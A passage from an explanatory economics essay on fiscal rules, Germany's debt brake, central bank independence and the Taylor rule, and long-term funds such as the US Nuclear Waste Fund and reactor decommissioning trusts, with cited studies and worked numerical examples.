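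Alonso and colleagues also estimated how quickly such gaps close. When a country is over its deficit limit, about 58 percent of the gap carries over to the next year, so a typical overshoot of 1.9 points takes four to five years to mostly disappear. For debt, 87 percent carries over, so about a quarter of the gap remains after ten years. Even these estimates may be too optimistic, because they measure the return to a country's own average rather than to the limit. A country that is usually 2 points over its limit counts as back to normal when it is 2 points over again.

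More than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules have changed them since the pandemic, and nearly half of the countries loosened their targets. The Eastern Caribbean currency union gave its members five more years, until 2035, to meet their debt limit. The West African monetary union suspended its rules in April 2020, let the underlying pact expire, and has not formally reinstated them. Halac and Yared's enforcement model implies that a government that cannot credibly punish breaches may do better with a looser limit that it will keep, but many of these revisions have not improved compliance.

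### Does a promised correction reassure lenders?

Investors seem to take a rule more seriously when it specifies what happens after a breach. Acalin and colleagues studied six countries whose rules require the government to tighten its budget when debt passes set thresholds: Armenia, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia. They looked at sovereign spreads, the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower.

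The study used synthetic controls. Spreads rise and fall around the world for many reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. For each of the six countries, the researchers built a weighted mix of other countries to estimate what its spread would have been without the new rule, then compared that estimate with the actual spread after the rule's approval. As a check, they ran the same procedure on the comparison countries, as if each had adopted a rule on the same date.

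After six months, spreads were about 10 percent lower than the comparison, or 30 basis points on average (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). After a year, they were more than 25 percent lower, or about 75 basis points. A reduction of 75 basis points would save €75 million a year on €10 billion of new debt.

This is decent evidence that investors value an automatic correction, but six countries is a small sample. A government that passes such a law may be making other reforms at the same time, and a synthetic control cannot separate their effects from the law's. The spreads also reflect what lenders expected in the first year, before most governments had faced a painful correction. Since 2020, Armenia and Costa Rica have revised their rules to exclude some public bodies or types of spending.

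### Do the rules cause the restraint?

Countries with fiscal rules tend to have smaller deficits, but the rules may not be the cause, a problem economists call endogeneity. Voters who dislike debt may elect thrifty politicians and also support a strict rule, in which case the budget would have been tight anyway. Governments may also adopt rules in a crisis, when deficits are unusually large. A rule can then look effective because deficits shrink as the crisis ends, or look useless because they stay large for a while, even if it is helping.

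*Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combines 30 studies from the previous decade in a meta-regression, which compares published results to see how a study's design affects its findings. Taken at face value, the studies suggest that rules restrain governments. But the effect depends partly on studies that ignored endogeneity, and there were signs of publication bias, in which researchers or journals favor striking results. Both problems made the estimates too imprecise to reach the usual levels of statistical significance. An earlier working-paper version (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2016) found that journals were more likely than working papers to report significant restraining effects.

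The meta-analysis considerably weakens the case for fiscal rules but does not show that they fail. With only a few dozen rich countries to study, all affected by the same recessions, even a worthwhile improvement could easily be statistically insignificant.

Newer studies haven't settled the question. López-Villavicencio (2024) studied EU countries using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect a country's fiscal rules but influence its budget only through those rules, and concluded that strong fiscal rules are not necessary for better discipline. Lehtimäki (2025), in *The fiscal and macroeconomic effects of fiscal rules*, compared countries with themselves over time and found that the EU's common pact had improved budget balances on average, even after accounting for national rules. The effects of national rules varied widely with their design and the level of government they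 covered.

The zero fines for Spain and Portugal don't fit well with the idea that an outside body enforces a limit better than a government enforces its own, although the pact could still work through publicity and pressure from other finance ministers. Alonso and colleagues found that advanced economies with better-designed rules exceeded their deficit limits by less, but they found no significant relationship in emerging and developing economies. This is a correlation, and thrifty governments may be more willing to write strict rules. Most plausibly, fiscal rules have a modest effect in some countries, and much of that effect depends on politicians who already want to comply.

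### Germany's debt brake

Germany has one of the world's strictest fiscal rules. In 2009 it added a "debt brake" to its constitution, limiting the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 percent of GDP. In an economy of about €4.5 trillion, that is roughly €16 billion a year. From 2020, the sixteen states could not run structural deficits. Parliament can suspend the limit in an emergency by a majority of its members if it also adopts a repayment plan. Any permanent change requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

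For most of the 2010s the brake was easy to obey. The economy grew, interest costs fell, and public debt dropped from about 80 percent of GDP in 2010 to about 60 percent in 2019. Finance ministers at the time were proud of balancing the budget, which went beyond what the rule required, so the brake doesn't explain all of the fall in debt.

The debt brake was seriously tested after the pandemic. Parliament suspended the limit for 2020, 2021 and 2022, and for 2021 it authorized more emergency borrowing than the government needed. In early 2022, a new coalition moved €60 billion of the unused borrowing authority into a fund for climate projects. That was about four times what the brake allowed in a normal year. The coalition's accounting method counted the borrowing toward 2021, when there was no effective limit, even though the government would spend the money years later.

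The opposition Christian Democrats sued, and in November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down the transfer. The judges ruled that the government had not adequately explained how climate spending related to the pandemic, that emergency credit for one year could not serve as a reserve for later years, and that parliament had changed the 2021 budget too late, after the year was over. The government froze new spending commitments and had parliament declare another emergency for 2023, when that year was almost over. A dispute over the 2025 budget and the debt brake helped bring down the coalition in November 2024.

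The rule held, but it caused serious political damage. The government could not overrule the rule's enforcer, and the opposition had the right to sue. Few other countries' rules have these safeguards.

The Christian Democrats won the election of February 2025 after campaigning to keep the brake. Within weeks they had agreed with the Social Democrats to amend it. Dullien (2026), in *Reform der Schuldenbremse*, sets out the main terms:

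- The government may borrow without limit for defense spending above 1 percent of GDP.
- A special fund can borrow €500 billion over 12 years for infrastructure and climate protection.
- The states together may run a structural deficit of 0.35 percent of GDP, which doubles the total for all levels of government to 0.7 percent.

The exceptions allow far more borrowing than the rule itself. The fund averages about €42 billion a year, more than two and a half times the original federal limit. NATO members have agreed to spend 3.5 percent of GDP on core defense by 2035. If Germany met that target and borrowed for everything above 1 percent of GDP, it would add about €110 billion a year, or seven times the limit. The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, calculated in its *Analyse zur Lage der Bundesfinanzen für die Beratungen zum Bundeshaushalt 2026* that spending, including special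 funds, would rise by almost 75 percent between 2019 and 2026. It attributed the new debt to the weakened rule and the new fund, and warned that structural problems remained unsolved.

The coalition also promised a more considered reform. Its agreement called for an expert commission and for legislation by the end of 2025, as quoted in Schuster-Johnson and Sigl-Glöckner's *Eine Agenda für die Expertenkommission zur Schuldenbremse* (2025). The commission only started work that September. By April 2026, Reuters' *Germany's debt brake reform fails to advance* (2026) was citing a report in the tabloid Bild that there would be no reform before the next election and that members were meeting as a formality. In July the members could not agree on a common plan and prepared three proposals for the finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, according to n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann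 sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026). Klingbeil still wanted a reform, but Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026) reported that in August the governing parties were as divided as the commission.

### Too rigid, or rigid enough to force a debate?

Many economists think the original limit was too tight. Schnitzer, who chairs the government's council of economic experts, argues in *Lektionen für die Reform der Schuldenbremse* (2026) that the rule was more restrictive than it needed to be before the 2025 reform. A rough calculation supports this view. If GDP grows by 3 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, and the government borrows 0.35 percent of it every year, debt eventually settles near 0.35 / 0.03, or about 12 percent of GDP. Hardly anyone thinks Germany needs to get its debt that low. Meanwhile, its bridges and railways were visibly deteriorating, and Russia's invasion of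 Ukraine had exposed the poor condition of its army.

Defenders of the brake reply that people who want to spend more will call any limit too rigid. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft's *„Modernisierung“ der Schuldenbremse* (2025) makes this argument and would tighten the rule further by counting implicit debts, such as unfunded pension promises. On this view, the brake worked in March 2025 because it prevented the government from borrowing hundreds of billions quietly. The coalition had to say what it wanted the money for and find a two-thirds majority, which meant winning over the Greens, who obtained €100 billion of the new fund for climate spending. This process was much more open than the €60 billion transfer, which had needed only an ordinary budget law.

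The amendment was also rushed, with about two weeks between the announcement and the vote in the Bundestag, the lower house. The coalition held the vote in the outgoing Bundestag because parties that might block the amendment would have more than a third of the seats in the new one. The two-thirds vote is less reassuring because voters had just chosen a different parliament. The defense exemption also has no ceiling, so for defense, Germany replaced a very tight rule with almost none.

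The criticism that Germany's debt brake is too rigid is weaker for defense, because the brake did not stop the country from reacting to a sudden threat. In June 2022, little more than three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, two-thirds of parliament approved a €100 billion fund for the armed forces. The brake was a bigger obstacle to repairing infrastructure, because bridges that get slightly worse every year don't create an emergency that would unite two-thirds of parliament. The infrastructure money finally came in a later package that also included money for defense.

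A supermajority requirement can protect a sensible limit, but it can also protect an outdated one until an unrelated crisis forces politicians to act, which is a bad sign for using such rules against slow, long-term risks. The commission's failure fits this pattern, since by then the governing parties had the money they most urgently wanted and so had less reason to compromise.

### Keeping debt off the books

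Governments often evade fiscal rules without openly breaking them. A rule covers a particular set of accounts, so a government can move borrowing to a special fund or state company that the rule excludes. It can also guarantee someone else's loan, or pay a private builder for a road over thirty years instead of borrowing to build it now. The public still bears the cost or the risk, but the reported deficit is smaller.

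In 2023, Germany's federal auditors examined the government's special funds and counted 29. The core budget for that year planned about €46 billion of new borrowing, but the auditors put the true figure, including the special funds, at about €193 billion, more than four times as much. Not all of the borrowing outside the core budget was evasion, since parliament had openly created the military fund and had approved emergency borrowing to hold down energy prices.

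Tax breaks can serve the same purpose. A government that may not spend another €1 billion on subsidies for a favored industry can cut the industry's taxes by €1 billion instead. *On the unintended consequence of fiscal rules* models a government that is tempted to overuse such hidden spending because a limit on ordinary spending doesn't cover it. A deficit limit would account for the lost revenue but not for the shift from visible to less visible spending.

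Tighter enforcement can increase evasion. Acalin and colleagues warn that overly harsh corrections encourage governments to use off-budget funds. A government that faces a wage freeze when its debt reaches 53 percent of GDP has a much stronger reason to hide debt than one that only has to submit a report. A strict trigger therefore needs accounts with broad coverage and an auditor who can look beyond them.

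Germany's constitution openly names the new €500 billion fund and states its size. But the government could still shift projects it had already planned from the core budget to the fund, and use the freed money for something else. The law tries to prevent this by requiring about 10 percent of the core budget to go to investment before the fund pays for extra projects. In *Die Zukunftsquote im Bundeshaushalt 2018*, a study of how much federal spending serves the future, Heinemann, Heinzel and Niebel (2026) found that the gap between the special funds and the core budget was still widening. Shifting projects would widen the gap, but so would a large new investment fund whose projects were all new.

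In Germany, much of the job of telling the difference falls to the Stability Council, whose members include the federal and state finance ministers. The people who draw up the budgets therefore also judge them. The economist Niklas Potrafke told the Bundestag in 2025 that looser rules required stricter monitoring, and that parliament should remind the council of its legal duties.

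## What do central bank mandates show?

Under a fiscal rule, politicians have to restrain themselves. For inflation, politicians in most countries instead set the goal and leave the decisions to unelected officials.

In Britain, the finance minister sets an inflation target, currently 2 percent, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor must explain why in a public letter. New Zealand pioneered this arrangement in 1989, and dozens of countries have since adopted something similar. Economists often call it "constrained discretion" because the bank decides how to meet the target but doesn't set it.

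The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), has more freedom. Congress told it to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", but didn't define any of them. The Fed decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2 percent inflation, so it has partly chosen its own goal.

### The temptation to surprise people

In 1983, the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea of time inconsistency to inflation and derived a simple formula for the damage. As in Athey and colleagues' model, the bank chooses inflation after workers have agreed on wages. If inflation, π, is higher than the rate workers expected, πᵉ, labor becomes cheaper in real terms and firms produce more. Output then exceeds its normal level by y = a(π − πᵉ) percent. The bank wants inflation at its target, π*, but would also like output to be k percent above normal. It minimizes

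½(π − π*)² + ½λ(y − k)²,

where λ is the weight it puts on output. Once workers have learned what to expect from such a bank, the result is

π = π* + λak, with y = 0.

Inflation is permanently too high, by an amount that grows with the temptation k, and output is no higher than it would otherwise be.

Suppose the target is 2 percent, a is 1, k is 4 and λ is 0.5. If workers expect 2 percent inflation, the bank will choose about 3.3 percent to get a small boom. Workers notice and expect 3.3 percent next time, so the bank has to raise inflation further to surprise them. This continues until inflation reaches 4 percent, where the bank thinks the harm from higher inflation would outweigh the benefit of another surprise.

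Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, objected that the central bankers he knew were not trying to push output above normal. If he was right, k is zero and the bias disappears. But a president facing an election may well have a large k, and then the bias depends on how much influence the president has over the bank.

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this problem without a formula for the interest rate, by having the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example above, a banker with a λ of 0.25 would produce inflation of 3 percent instead of 4. The disadvantage appears when something unexpected happens after workers have agreed on wages, such as an oil shock that would cut output by 3 percent if the bank did nothing.

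| | Banker who shares the public's views (λ = 0.5) | Stricter banker (λ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation in a normal year | 4% | 3% |
| Inflation after the shock | 5% | 3.6% |
| Output after the shock | 2% below normal | 2.4% below normal |

A central banker who is stricter about inflation allows a deeper recession, so Rogoff concluded that the best appointee is stricter than the public but still cares about output. This works only if the government cannot easily replace the banker later, and the same is true of a pro-business regulator appointed to reassure investors.

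In newer models, firms set prices partly according to the inflation they expect. A promise about next year's inflation can therefore help the economy this year, but the bank may want to break it when next year comes. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2017), in *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model*, found that society should then give the bank a range of permitted inflation rates that moves with its earlier promises. The bottom of the range matters when the bank has promised extra inflation and no longer wants to deliver it. If the range can't move, it should be so wide that it never constrains the bank.

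This result raises doubts about real inflation targets, which rarely change. However, the central bank in this model has exactly the same goals as the public and faces no political pressure, so the result provides little evidence about how much a fixed target protects against a president who wants low interest rates.

### The Taylor rule

A legislature could also bind the interest rate itself. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a formula that matched the Fed's recent behavior surprisingly well:

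interest rate = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5 × output gap.

Here r* is the neutral real rate, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Under the formula, the bank raises its rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation.

If inflation is 4 percent, output is at its normal level and the neutral real rate is 2 percent, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 percent. If the neutral rate is 0.5 percent, the rule gives 5.5 percent. Nobody can observe the neutral rate, so a central bank could follow the formula exactly and still set a badly wrong interest rate. Taylor assumed a neutral rate of 2 percent, but by 2019 the typical Fed policymaker's estimate was about 0.5 percent, and in 2023 two models from different branches of the Fed produced estimates more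 than a percentage point apart.

The output gap causes trouble in monetary rules, as it does in fiscal rules. Athanasios Orphanides applied Taylor's formula to the figures that officials had in the 1970s, when they thought the economy had far more spare capacity than it did. The formula gave interest rates close to the ones the Fed chose, so following it would probably not have prevented the worst American inflation since the 1940s.

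In an interview with Columbia Business School, Pierre Yared said that the Taylor rule described US policy well until the global financial crisis. The rule then prescribed negative interest rates, which the Fed never set. He suggests that the Fed follow the rule in ordinary times and switch to an inflation target in extraordinary times. This would keep most of the rule's predictability, but someone would still have to decide what counts as extraordinary.

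Republicans in Congress tried several times to write a rule into law. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2015 and 2017 that would have required the Fed to state a formula for its interest rate, compare it with Taylor's rule and explain any differences. The bills set the neutral rate in Taylor's rule at 2 percent. If the true neutral rate was 0.5 percent, the benchmark would have been 1.5 points too high at every meeting until Congress amended the law. Neither bill passed the Senate.

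Janet Yellen, who chaired the Fed at the time, said it would be a grave mistake to tie policy to a mathematical rule. She argued that following one after the financial crisis would have kept unemployment high for longer, and that the bills would have let congressional auditors second-guess interest rate decisions almost immediately. Her first objection was somewhat overstated, since the Fed could have written its own formula and changed it. The second was stronger, because a requirement to explain every departure can become a way to apply political pressure. Since 2017 the Fed has voluntarily published the results of several such rules, usually twice a year, but it is free to ignore them.

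### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence in 1993. They compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had much lower inflation. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, averaged about 3 percent, while New Zealand and Spain, with some of the least independent, averaged about 8 percent. Growth and unemployment had no clear relationship with independence. This is roughly what Barro and Gordon's model predicts, because in the model a central bank that gives in to the temptation to inflate raises inflation without improving growth or employment.

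But 16 countries is a small sample, and the causation may run the other way. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, so they might have voted for low inflation under any central bank law. Adam Posen argued that powerful financial industries, which dislike inflation, explain both independent banks and stable prices. Independence is also hard to measure. Alex Cukierman and colleagues found in 1992 that legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where turnover among central bank governors was a better predictor.

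Later studies have more data, but their findings still conflict. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) examined 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, especially in democracies. Philipp Baumann and colleagues (2021) used newer methods for separating cause from correlation and found no strong evidence that long-lasting independence lowers inflation.

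Thomas Drechsel studied political pressure within one country, which avoids some of the problems of comparing Germany with Spain. He collected records of US presidents' contacts with Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had unusually many before the 1972 election, while he was urging the Fed's chairman to keep interest rates low. Drechsel estimated that six months of pressure half as intense as Nixon's would eventually raise the price level by several percent, without a lasting gain in output. The estimate relies heavily on one president, but Nixon's White House tapes leave little doubt about what he wanted.

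Turkey is a more extreme case. President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years, and in late 2021 the bank cut its interest rate from 19 to 14 percent while inflation was rising. Official inflation reached 85 percent a year later.

Central bank independence probably lowers inflation, but by less than Alesina and Summers's comparison suggests. A legal guarantee does little to protect independence if the president can fire the governor anyway.

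### The Fed's late response in 2021

In August 2020 the Fed adopted a new strategy. Inflation had mostly been below 2 percent since 2012, and interest rates were so low that the Fed had little room to cut them in a recession. It therefore announced that after a period of low inflation it would aim for inflation "moderately" above 2 percent "for some time", to raise the average. It also said it would respond to shortfalls in employment, but would no longer raise rates merely because employment looked too high.

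The strategy sounded like a rule, but the Fed never said how many years went into the average or how far inflation could rise. A month later it was more specific, promising to keep interest rates near zero until the economy had reached maximum employment and inflation had reached 2 percent and was on course to moderately exceed that for a while.

By June 2021, inflation was about 4 percent on the measure the Fed targets. The Taylor rule would have given an interest rate of 4 percent, using the lower estimate of the neutral rate and output 3 percent below normal. The Fed kept its rate near zero until March 2022, when consumer prices were rising by almost 8 percent a year. Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022.

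The promise contributed to the delay, because it required the Fed to wait for full employment even after inflation had passed 2 percent. Christina and David Romer, who studied the Fed's records, concluded in 2024 that the new framework had slowed its response. But the Fed had also said it would adjust its policy if risks emerged that threatened its goals. Officials didn't use this escape clause because they thought the inflation would soon pass. In June 2021 the typical Fed policymaker expected inflation of 2.1 percent in 2022, and it turned out to be nearly 6.

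Unlike the Fed, the Bank of England had made no promise to push inflation above its target, yet it started raising rates only three months before the Fed, and British inflation peaked at 11.1 percent. Britain suffered a worse energy shock, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the main fault was in judgment. Forecasters on both sides of the Atlantic misread a mixture of shortages, expensive energy and strong demand, and the Fed's promise made the consequences of this error worse.

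The Taylor rule might not have done much better. An interest rate of 4 percent in June 2021, when US unemployment was still close to 6 percent, could have caused a lot of damage, and it would not have increased the supply of computer chips or natural gas. But with the rule in place, officials would at least have had to explain much earlier why they were keeping rates at zero.

The 2 percent target itself remained fairly credible. Even in 2022, most people expected inflation to return close to normal in the long run, so the Fed didn't need a severe recession to bring inflation down. By mid-2023, consumer price inflation was about 3 percent and unemployment was still below 4 percent.

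In August 2025 the Fed dropped its plan to make up for low inflation by overshooting its 2 percent target later, along with the language about employment shortfalls. It kept the target and its practice of reviewing the strategy about every five years. Jerome Powell, then the chair, said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant because the inflation that arrived was neither deliberate nor moderate.

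### A chair who makes fewer promises

Kevin Warsh replaced Powell on May 22, 2026. He had called for lower interest rates while seeking the job, as President Trump wanted, but ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026) reports that he changed his emphasis after taking over. At a conference on July 1, he said the Fed would remain independent and that anyone who expected it to accept inflation above 2 percent would be disappointed. Perhaps the office changed his views, but inflation had also reached 4.2 percent in May, which would have made a rate cut hard for anyone to defend.

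Warsh opposes forward guidance, which tells the public what the bank is likely to do with interest rates. In June he declined to submit a forecast, although his colleagues did. He also didn't commit to holding a press conference after every meeting, according to Cortright's *Warsh Sets Up Five Task Forces To Make Changes to Federal Reserve* (2026), though he held one in October. Bigger changes may follow. Derby's *Fed’s Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026) reported that Warsh was appointing five task forces to review the main areas of monetary policy and hoped most would finish by the end of the year.

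A central bank that makes no promises about interest rates can't be bound by a bad promise, as the Fed was in 2021. But Waki and colleagues found that forward guidance is most useful when the economy is far from normal, so Warsh may miss it in the next deep recession. His approach also leaves outsiders with less to check. If the Fed neither follows a formula nor says what it plans to do, the public has to judge it by inflation, which responds to interest rates only after a long delay.

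In early July the Fed's interest rate was about 3.6 percent. With inflation at 4.2 percent and output at its normal level, the Taylor rule gives 5.8 percent if the neutral rate is 0.5 percent and 7.3 percent if it is 2 percent, so the Fed's rate was far too low by this standard. But the war with Iran had pushed up gas prices, which were already falling after a peace agreement, so there was a reasonable case for waiting to see whether inflation would fall by itself. Fed officials had made much the same case in 2021, and it turned out to be wrong.

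### Who can fire a central banker?

Members of the Fed's Board of Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump became the first president in the Fed's 111-year history to try to fire a governor. He cited allegations that the governor, Lisa Cook, had made false statements on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Cook denies the allegations.

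On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Cook could keep her job while she challenged her dismissal. The Court held that the law entitled her to notice of the charges and a chance to respond, which Trump had not given her. It also rejected the government's claim that courts can't review a president's reasons. Cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, a president could use any past mistake as a pretext, and governors would have this in mind whenever they voted. So a threat of dismissal can influence interest rates even if the president never carries it out.

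The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or serious enough, so Trump could try again with better procedure. By August his administration was doing so, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor* (2026). PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that in October he set up a committee to question her. Its three members are Trump's top economic adviser and two of his appointees, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). In November Cook refused to attend a December hearing, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. White House officials had warned that the committee might hold her absence against her.

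A right to a hearing gives a Fed governor little protection when the president picks the panel. Requiring a substantial cause for removal protects the governor more, provided that judges enforce it. The presidents of the Fed's regional banks also vote on interest rates, so replacing one governor would not give the White House control.

Most other regulators lost their protection from removal on the same day. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and it overruled a precedent from 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Its companion analysis, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*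 (2026), describes the Fed as the only exception so far.

The Court justified the exception mainly by citing history. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 and put it under private directors, because Alexander Hamilton feared that politicians would give in to "the temptations of momentary exigencies". The three dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. In *Cook*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

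Hamilton's argument applies at least as well to nuclear safety, where the temptation to save money now and leave the danger to later generations is even stronger. But nuclear regulation has no precedent from 1791, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have trouble claiming the same exception. Trump had already fired one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

Congress still has some ways to restrain a commission whose members the president can fire. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a supermajority vote for major decisions. On a commission balanced between the parties, that would require the support of at least one minority-party member. This would make safety requirements harder to weaken, but also harder to strengthen. Congress could also write the most important limits into statute, which a president cannot change alone. This approach fits Halac and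 Yared's finding that the case for instructions over targets gets stronger as an official's bias increases.

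## Can a payout formula protect money for the far future?

Lawmakers who don't trust their successors to pay for something can put the money in a fund now. The fund's terms cover what goes in, what may come out each year and who can change those rules. The deposits might come from a gift, a fee on electricity or a share of oil royalties. A donor's terms can be very hard to change after the donor dies, but a legislature can usually rewrite the terms of its own fund by an ordinary vote.

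Small differences in the payout rate matter a lot over long periods. If a fund starts at 100, earns a return of r after inflation and pays out a share p at the end of each year, its value after n years is

100 × [(1 + r)(1 − p)]ⁿ.

With a return of 4 percent, the results for two payout rates are:

| | 3% payout | 5% payout |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in year 1 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Payment in year 50 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
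| Fund after 50 years | 155 | 55 |
| Fund after 100 years | 240 | 30 |

The fund keeps its value if it pays out about 3.85 percent a year. Paying out 5 percent produces larger payments for the first 25 years, so most of the people who choose that rate will have left office before anyone is worse off. US tax law nevertheless requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets a year, because Congress was more worried that foundations would hoard money than that they would shrink.

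Unlike a percentage payout, a fixed payment can empty a fund. If the fund in this example paid 5 a year, adjusted for inflation, it would run out after about 41 years. Choosing the percentage still requires a forecast of returns, though. If the return is 2 percent instead of 4, even the fund paying 3 percent shrinks to 59 after 50 years.

### The Nuclear Waste Fund

The United States has a fund for nuclear waste that almost never pays out. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 charged power companies 0.1 cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold, so a company selling 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year from one reactor paid $8 million. In return, the Department of Energy had to start collecting their spent fuel by January 31, 1998. The department also had to review the fee regularly and propose a change if it no longer matched the expected cost of disposal. The department left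 the fee at 0.1 cent for three decades, while consumer prices more than doubled.

The fund held $51.4 billion at the end of September 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Since 1983, power companies had paid in $21.8 billion, and interest and other revenues had added $37.3 billion. The whole waste program had spent $11.5 billion, most of it on Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the only site where the law allows a permanent repository. For 2027, the department asked to draw $12.04 million, according to its *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. That is about 0.02 percent of the fund, and part of the money requested would pay to guard and maintain the unused site.

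Congress approved Yucca Mountain in 2002, and the department applied for a license in 2008. Two years later the Obama administration abandoned the project for policy rather than engineering reasons, according to a House hearing memo reprinted in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). The power companies kept paying about $750 million a year for a repository the government no longer intended to build, and they sued, along with state utility regulators.

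The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the Department of Energy in November 2013. The law required the energy secretary to determine each year whether the fee was too high or too low. After an earlier ruling required the department to do this, it estimated that the fund could end up anywhere between a $2 trillion deficit and a $4.9 trillion surplus, and said it could not reach a conclusion. Silberman (2013), in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, wrote for the court that this range was useless and compared it to the "razzle dazzle" song from the musical *Chicago*. The department could no longer use Yucca Mountain's costs because it had given up on the site, and its alternative plan assumed several things that the law forbade.

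The court ordered the secretary to propose to Congress a fee of zero. Under the 1982 act, such a change takes effect unless Congress intervenes within 90 days. The department stopped collecting the fee in May 2014. The government had argued that a zero fee might push the cost onto future customers. Silberman replied that any change to the fee raises that issue, and that the companies would still have to pay for disposal eventually. Payments can resume once the government revives Yucca Mountain or Congress adopts another plan. At the old rate, the companies would have paid roughly $9 billion more by now.

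The fee was collected automatically, but Congress has to approve every withdrawal in its annual budget, and the government's accounting discourages it from doing so. Cawley (2015) explained the problem to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Congressional Budget Office in *The Federal Government's Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act*. The government counted the fees as income when they arrived, which had reduced deficits by a net $14 billion by 2015, and it can't count them again when it builds a repository. Spending from the fund therefore looks like new spending, and a repository has to compete with other programs for money even though fees have already been collected for it. The fund's balance consists of Treasury securities, so to spend it the government has to raise the cash through taxes, borrowing or cuts elsewhere.

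Paying for the delay requires no vote. Power companies have successfully sued the government for the cost of storing waste it should have collected, and the money comes from a permanent account for legal claims against the government. Hill Heat puts the total so far at $12.2 billion, with up to $44 billion more to come. In fiscal year 2025, these payments came to $1.1 billion, about 50 times what the waste program spent.

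There is a reasonable argument for annual control. In 2008 the department estimated that disposal would cost $96 billion over more than a century, and few legislatures would let an agency spend that much without supervision, especially at a site that the host state opposed. But in the 1982 act, Congress took much more care over collecting the money than over getting it spent. The Trump administration is now looking for other hosts, and by September 2026 had signed preliminary agreements with six states about "innovation campuses" that could handle waste. Acharya (2026) noted in *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan* that the White House will need Congress's support for this too.

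### A separate trust for each reactor

American reactor owners also have to save for dismantling their plants, and they can spend this money much more easily, without a vote in Congress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* contains the rules. Owners commonly keep the money in a trust they don't control, and they report its balance at least every two years. After a plant closes, the owner can spend 3 percent of the required minimum on planning and another 20 percent once it has filed a decommissioning plan and waited 90 days. It can spend the rest after submitting a detailed cost estimate.

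The minimum comes from a formula. For a pressurized water reactor, the most common American type, the basic amount in 1986 dollars is $105 million if the reactor produces at least 3,400 megawatts of heat, and less if it is smaller. The owner multiplies this by

0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B,

where L, E and B show how many times the costs of labor, energy and waste burial have risen since 1986. Short and Toyooka, in *Report on Waste Burial Charges*, a draft of the NRC's latest update, work through the example of a large reactor in Texas. Labor costs there were 3.20 times their 1986 level in 2024, energy costs 3.373 times and burial costs 6.65 times. The minimum was therefore

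$105 million × (0.65 × 3.20 + 0.13 × 3.373 + 0.22 × 6.65) = $418 million.

Texas has its own disposal site. If the same reactor were in a southern state without one, B would be 12.405 and the minimum would be $551 million.

Critics said from the start that the formula's estimates were too low. In 1988, the year the NRC adopted the formula, *NRC's Decommissioning Cost Estimates*, a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, compared the NRC's figures with a consulting firm's estimates for 25 plants. The NRC's were 29 percent lower on average. In 2012 GAO looked at 12 reactors whose owners had made detailed estimates. The formula gave 84 to 103 percent of the owner's estimate at seven of them, but only 57 to 76 percent at the other five. The worst case was Indian Point 3, near New York City. The Society of Environmental Journalists reported that the formula gave $474 million for it, while the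 owner's estimate was $836 million.

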